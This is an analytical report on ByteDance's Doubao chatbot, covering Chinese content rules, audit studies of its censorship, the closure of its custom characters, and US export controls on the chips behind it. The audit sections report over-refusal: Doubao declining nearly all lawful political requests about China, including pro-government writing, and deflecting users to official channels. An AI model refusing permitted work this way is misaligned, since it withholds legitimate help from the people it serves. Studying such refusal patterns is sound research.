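Control can begin with the training data. Under the standard, companies must reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", and filter the rest. State media can also influence a model by making up a large part of the available text. Waight and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that this can affect even systems a government doesn't regulate. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. Doubao's models probably have the same tendency, but that is an inference from other models.

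There is direct evidence for several later stages. In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues asked five Chinese services 80 sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, repeating each one five times. They also intercepted the traffic between the browser and each company's servers, which let them distinguish a filter's block from a refusal written by the model.

Doubao blocked some questions before the model had written anything, showing the user an apology and a pop-up that suggested another subject. Nearly 89 per cent of its blocks were of this kind. In both forms of Chinese, the questions blocked this way included what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, when the army killed pro-democracy protesters, and the meaning of "May 35th", a way of writing 4 June that avoids the banned date. In a few other cases, a filter cut off a reply after Doubao had written most of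 it, and the same apology appeared.

Eleven of Doubao's 1,200 replies were short refusals with no sign of a filter, which suggests they came from tuning, the later training that teaches a model how to respond. One such refusal came in response to a question about why "Are you speaking for the Party or for the people?" had become a popular phrase online. Across the services, questions that drew this kind of refusal typically did so in about three of five attempts.

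Toutiao, ByteDance's own news platform, supplied 22 per cent of the links Doubao retrieved. ByteDance moderates Toutiao under Chinese law, so relying on it probably narrows what Doubao finds, but ByteDance also has commercial reasons to favour its own site. Doubao retrieved New York Times links for six replies and blocked none of those replies, although the newspaper's site is inaccessible in mainland China. The researchers saw DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu block replies after a search had finished, but did not see Doubao do so.

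### Doubao blocks little but refuses a lot

Doubao blocked far fewer questions than its rivals in that study. The figures show how many of the 80 questions each service blocked at least once.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

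The researchers connected from outside mainland China, so users inside the mainland may see more blocking. But China Media Project also found Doubao less strict than some rivals in August 2025, after police in the city of Jiangyou beat people at protests that followed a case of teenage bullying. Doubao gave information about the bullying but warned the user to talk about something else, while DeepSeek began an answer about the Jiangyou police and then deleted it. Doubao also gave a detailed answer about the trial of two human rights journalists, which DeepSeek refused to discuss.

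An answer that gets past the filters may still be evasive. In *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, Zhang (2025) put the same questions to Doubao, DeepSeek, Ernie, ChatGPT and Claude. Doubao refused all four questions about Tiananmen. When asked why the Communist Party suppresses dissent, it treated the question as misinformation and replied that the Party welcomes feedback through official channels. ChatGPT and Claude gave the Party's reasons alongside criticism. The study is small and gives no refusal rates, but it shows that counting blocked answers would miss some of the control over what Doubao says.

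The most detailed results for Doubao are also the least favourable. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests from an "ordinary citizen" about lawful, peaceful political activity. Half asked for help organising other people, for instance in a strike over a minimum-wage policy, and half asked for help with research and writing that the citizen would do alone. In each half, equal numbers of requests supported and opposed the government's policy. They set every request in China, a foreign democracy and invented towns, changing only the names of the places and the government.

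In English, Doubao refused 71 of the 72 requests about China (98.6 per cent) and 44 of the 72 about foreign countries (61.1 per cent). The four Chinese models in the study (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) together refused 86.1 per cent of the requests about China and 24.0 per cent of those about foreign countries. Four American models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refused 22.9 per cent of the requests about China and none of those about foreign countries.

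Doubao accounted for nearly two thirds of the Chinese group's refusals of requests about foreign countries. The other three models refused only about 12 per cent of those requests. Doubao seems to avoid political subjects in general, and to avoid them more when they concern China.

Doubao also refused requests to write in support of the government. Eighteen of the requests about China asked only for help writing in favour of an official policy, and Doubao must have refused at least 17 of these, since it answered only one of the 72 requests. This is hard to reconcile with the standard, under which a model should answer anything that isn't obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to produce illegal content. Doubao could still pass the over-refusal test, because the result depends on which questions are in the question bank.

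In a separate test in Chinese, the researchers asked the models only to label how far each activity involved organising people. Doubao refused 62 of 432 times, always over political organising in China, and the other three Chinese models never refused.

These results don't necessarily contradict the low number of blocks in 2025. Ablove and colleagues mostly asked for information and counted blocks by filters, whereas Liu and colleagues asked for help with political tasks and counted refusals of any kind. Doubao may well explain a political event but refuse to help anyone act on it. The two studies are also eighteen months apart, and new models came out in between.

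Counting refusals can also overlook deflections, such as directing the user to official channels. When Liu and colleagues repeated their requests in Chinese, the four Chinese models deflected in 23 per cent of their political answers, compared with 2 per cent in English. An English-language audit could therefore miss much of what Doubao's users in China encounter.

### What studies of other Chinese models add

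Pan and Xu's study is the best evidence on whether the rules themselves cause refusals, though it did not include Doubao. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent. Some of the Chinese models' answers were also false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

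The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, so a general lack of ability is unlikely to explain it. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, was also the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. That is consistent with the rules making models more restrictive, but ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish a causal link.

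None of these rates can show Doubao's rate, because Chinese companies' models differ so much. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 prompts designed to test for censorship, while DeepSeek's R1 showed a strong pattern of censorship on the same set.

### The case for the rules and the case against

The government holds in Article 3 that development and security deserve equal emphasis and that regulation should be "tolerant and cautious". According to the standard's introduction, minimum safety requirements are urgent because AI services are now widely used and have created new risks. This is a reasonable case for many of the rules, since a service with hundreds of millions of users can do real damage if it leaks personal information or gives bad medical advice.

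Companies have practical reasons to accept a published standard, because pass marks are easier to plan for than a general duty to uphold socialist values. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 version, but ByteDance is not listed as a drafter.

Critics object mainly to the political rules. China Media Project argues that chatbots are becoming part of the Party's censorship system just as millions of people start to rely on them for information. The weekly keyword updates let a company restrict a subject within days of a protest, long before it could train a new model.

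Liu and colleagues argue that the models' refusals also harm the government by depriving it of some useful information. Earlier research found that Chinese censors tolerated a good deal of criticism while suppressing attempts to organise, partly because officials learn from criticism what is going wrong. Chinese models also refuse much criticism that involves no organising. Judging by the incentives, I think the most likely reason is that companies are being cautious, but the study could not separate this from the effects of safety training or training data.

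### Whether the restrictions reach Dola

The Interim Measures don't directly apply to Dola, because ByteDance offers it outside China. Dola's move to Seed models could still have brought some of Doubao's restrictions with it. ByteDance can leave its Chinese filters out of a foreign service, but refusals learned in training stay in the model unless the company trains them out.

None of these audits tested Dola before or after the change, so they provide no evidence that its answers have become more restrictive. Liu and colleagues recorded English-language refusals from Doubao, which makes the concern reasonable, but their results don't show whether the model or a filter around it caused the refusals.

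### The end of Doubao's custom characters

Chinese rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate human personality and communication to provide "sustained emotional interaction", according to *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026). The risks listed in the rules include addiction, harm to mental health, leaks of private information and extremist ideas. Customer service, workplace assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they involve sustained emotional interaction.

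Doubao had offered many custom agents, some made by ByteDance and others by users. A user could give an agent a name, a fixed personality and a way of speaking, and use it as a tutor, a role-playing character or a companion. On 3 July, Doubao told users that the whole feature would close on the day the rules took effect. The notice cited "product function adjustments" and, in Chen's account, did not attribute the closure to the rules. The timing makes the connection fairly clear, especially as Alibaba announced a similar closure for Qwen the next morning.

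ByteDance removed more than the rules appear to require, since a tutor or a writing assistant with a custom style could have qualified for an exemption. But it would have been hard to separate harmless agents from companions, because a user can become attached to a character built for another purpose. After 15 October, users could no longer view or recover the related data in the app, so people who had spent months talking to a character also lost their record of those conversations.

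## Where the computing power comes from, and the export controls on it

ByteDance needs chips both to train new models and to run existing ones. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token it processes, so Seed1.5-Thinking, with 20 billion active parameters, needs about 40 billion operations per token. At that rate, processing 180 trillion tokens a day would occupy roughly 280,000 H200s, powerful chips from the American company Nvidia, if each ran at 30 per cent of its rated speed. The real number could be much lower, because reused text needs little new computation and many requests go to smaller models. It could also be higher, because video takes a lot of computation and the service needs spare capacity for busy hours.

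Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. If ByteDance built the 5-trillion-parameter model it has reportedly discussed, with a tenth of the parameters active, and trained it on 100 trillion tokens, it would need 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That equals about six weeks of the daily workload above, and the chips couldn't be used to serve users while they were training the model.

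A company can train a model in any country where it has enough chips in one place. Answering users works best on chips near them, and sending Chinese users' conversations abroad would raise legal problems under China's data rules. Chips outside China are therefore probably more useful to ByteDance for training, and for running Dola, than for running Doubao.

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned capital spending of 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) for 2026, including 85 billion yuan for AI processors. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that the company was considering $70 billion for 2026, about three times the earlier figure, and $100 billion for 2027. ByteDance has not confirmed the higher figures. At the early 2026 rate, a year of Doubao's revenue would cover less than a day of spending under even the smaller plan.

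### Nvidia chips bought for China

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since 7 October 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its first rule covered chips that combined high computing power with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its chips and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800.

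Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a second package that BIS announced in October 2023 to close such loopholes. The package dropped the link-speed test and relied on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The main limit was 4,800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400. The H200, which Nvidia could not then sell to China, has a TPP of about 15,800.

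ByteDance bought these reduced chips in large numbers. The Chinese outlet LatePost reported in June 2023 that ByteDance had already ordered more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips that year. The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, a little under half of Microsoft's total. Many of the Chinese companies' chips were H20s, so the two companies trailed Microsoft by more in computing power than in number of chips.

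Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then agreed that summer to grant licences. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into practice in January by changing the policy on such licences from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

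Under the terms in the Federal Register, a seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The exports may not take manufacturing capacity away from American orders, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Beijing has also limited purchases of Nvidia chips. In September 2025 the CAC, which also clears chatbots, told companies including ByteDance to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for China, according to the Financial Times. Two months later, The Information reported that regulators had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. In January 2026 Reuters reported that China had given ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent conditional approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them. Beijing seems to want its companies to have enough Nvidia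 chips to compete, but few enough that they still buy Chinese ones.

### Renting chips abroad

ByteDance can also rent chips. Typically, a cloud company buys the chips and installs them in a data centre outside China. The customer's engineers upload their code and data over the internet, run the job and download the results. The customer pays by the hour or reserves a block of chips for several years.

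This was lawful because American export rules covered the movement of goods, software and technology. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that the rules did not apply to supplying computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Beijing could therefore use a chip in Malaysia without anyone exporting the chip to China.

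It mattered who owned the chip. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even for a site in another country, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. ByteDance could rent 10,000 restricted chips in Malaysia, but its own Malaysian subsidiary could not buy them without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated this on 31 May, after its decision not to enforce another rule had caused confusion. Lawyers regarded the guidance as a clarification, although Beijing criticised it, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

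The largest rental reported for ByteDance involves Aolani Cloud, a young company based in Singapore. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the two were planning to install about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Aolani would own the hardware and ByteDance would use it. Nvidia replied that the export rules intentionally allow cloud companies to build and operate outside restricted countries.

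ByteDance also depends on companies that supply data centres. The largest is DayOne, according to 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026). Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. TechSpot does not name those customers, so its report does not show whether ByteDance was one of them.

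Smuggling, which is illegal, means moving restricted chips into China without a licence, often through a buyer in another country. In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot, the startup behind Kimi, of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of using them remotely through a company in Thailand. Most lawyers at the time thought the export rules did not prohibit such remote use. The accusation did not involve ByteDance.

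### How Washington narrowed the rental route

Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on benchmarks, drew attention to chip rentals. A few days after the White House accusation, BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely and those where black markets moved chips into China. *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that it was unclear whether BIS could regulate cloud contracts. The House had passed a bill to give it that power, but the Senate had not.

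In early November Nvidia set its own limits on how much of its cloud customers' revenue could come from China. On 16 November BIS filed for publication a rule that went much further, and the rule took effect three days later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) avoids part of the legal difficulty by regulating the chips instead of the rental contract. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide and also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

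| Situation | Treatment since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A seller supplies advanced chips to ByteDance or its subsidiaries | Licence needed, as before |
| A seller supplies chips to a data centre that will rent significant computing power to Chinese companies | Licence needed, in any country |
| A data centre was already renting them that much | Licence needed within 90 days |
| A data centre starts doing so later, with chips it already has | Licence needed |
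| A company without an American parent buys chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, whoever its customers are |
| A data centre runs commercial recommender systems for a Chinese company | Exempt from the rental rule |

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 by Nvidia's specifications, so about 330 of them reach the threshold, as do about 760 H200s. The cluster that ByteDance and Aolani reportedly planned would exceed it more than a hundredfold. BIS counts data centres together if they are linked to share work, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips across them.

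The 90-day period applies only to data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold, and it ends on 17 February 2027. An operator that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions". This gives BIS leverage over operators whose chips have already left the United States, because they will need newer ones. ByteDance kept its rented capacity on 19 November, but it may lose some in February if operators can't get licences.

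BIS's exemption for recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, could matter a great deal to ByteDance. TikTok's video feed depends on such a system, and BIS gives social media companies as an example. The exemption is unlikely to cover Dola or the training of Seed's language models, because chatbots are a different use. But the same chip can do both kinds of work, and an operator may struggle to tell which kind a customer is doing.

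The legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remains unsettled. Morrison Foerster's lawyers call the rule's claims about it "significant but contestable". Wiley Rein's reading, that export controls did not bar those rentals, is more common, but operators can't be sure that BIS will accept it. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still change it.

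### The effect on lenders

The first visible effect was on the loans that data centre companies use to buy chips. On 25 November Bloomberg reported that banks and funds had slowed or paused financing for projects serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Four loans worth $7.8 billion in total faced delays, further reviews or missing lenders, according to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). Most of that total was a single $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres.

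Aolani's loan is much smaller, at $480 million, but it has the clearest connection to ByteDance. Some accounts described the loans as frozen, but for Aolani's, 中财网 reports only that banks have been asking the company more questions. Another borrower, Digital Halo, lost one of its lenders, and DayOne suspended plans to list in the United States. Faisal found no report of a cancelled loan.

By early December, some lenders wanted proof of an American export licence before they would release money for chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). An operator may therefore need a licence to get its loan as well as its chips. Rich customers like ByteDance could replace some of the borrowed money by paying more in advance, but that would not solve the licensing problem.

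### Chinese chips and ByteDance's own designs

On 2 December Reuters reported that spending plans for 2027 were shifting towards Chinese chips. ByteDance has long wanted these but has had trouble getting enough. An earlier Reuters report said it had ordered more than 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips in 2024 but had received fewer than 30,000 by July. Huawei's output has grown since then, but so has ByteDance's need for computing power.

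Chinese chips can do at least some of the training. Seed says it pretrained Seed-OSS, its downloadable 36-billion-parameter model, on Chinese chips. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, used 12 trillion tokens, which implies about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The hypothetical 5-trillion-parameter model would need more than a hundred times as many, spread across far more chips. Larger clusters break down more often and spend more time passing data between chips, so success with Seed-OSS doesn't show whether ByteDance could train its next flagship on Chinese chips.

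Running a finished model is easier to move to different hardware than training one, because each copy needs only a small group of chips. ByteDance could use Chinese chips to answer Doubao's users and keep its Nvidia chips for training. The main obstacle would be getting enough Chinese chips.

ByteDance may also be designing its own chip. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the company was developing one called SeedChip, for running models, and was discussing production with Samsung. ByteDance reportedly planned to make at least 100,000 in 2026 and eventually up to 350,000. The company said that information about its chip project was inaccurate, without giving details.

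The November rule could make such a chip harder to produce. Foreign manufacturers must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data centre chip unless they can show that it isn't, and BIS has given them fewer ways to do so when the designer is Chinese. ByteDance might have to use a Chinese factory instead, where it would compete with Huawei and others for limited capacity.

### The argument over closing the route

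BIS defends the rule by arguing that a company gets the same computing power from a rented chip as from one it owns, so controlling only shipments leaves a gap. It also argues that this computing power could help China develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. The first argument is hard to dispute. The second is weaker when applied to ByteDance, since BIS presents no evidence that the company's rented chips have served such purposes. The rule depends on where a company has its headquarters rather than on how it uses the chips, presumably because BIS can't inspect what every customer does with a model after training it.

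Before he briefly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, Jensen Huang lobbied Trump to keep the controls loose, arguing that competition from American companies abroad would help hold back Chinese rivals. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in loose controls, because it loses sales when customers are restricted. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

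The US government was divided as well. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), although BIS normally drafts such rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted until the White House forced it to act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already accused Commerce of blocking action on Megaspeed for months. The division matters for ByteDance's suppliers because Commerce will review the licence applications case by case, with a lot of discretion.

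Huang's argument depends on whether ByteDance could replace rented Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. If it could, the rule would send money to Huawei and barely slow Seed down. The unfilled Ascend order suggests that ByteDance was already buying about as many Chinese chips as it could get, at least in 2024. In that case, losing the rentals would leave it with less computing power for the next year or two. Huang has a stronger case over a longer period, since guaranteed demand gives Chinese chipmakers the money and a reason to expand. But Beijing was already creating some of that demand by restricting Nvidia purchases, and it would probably have continued to do so even if Washington had still allowed the rentals.
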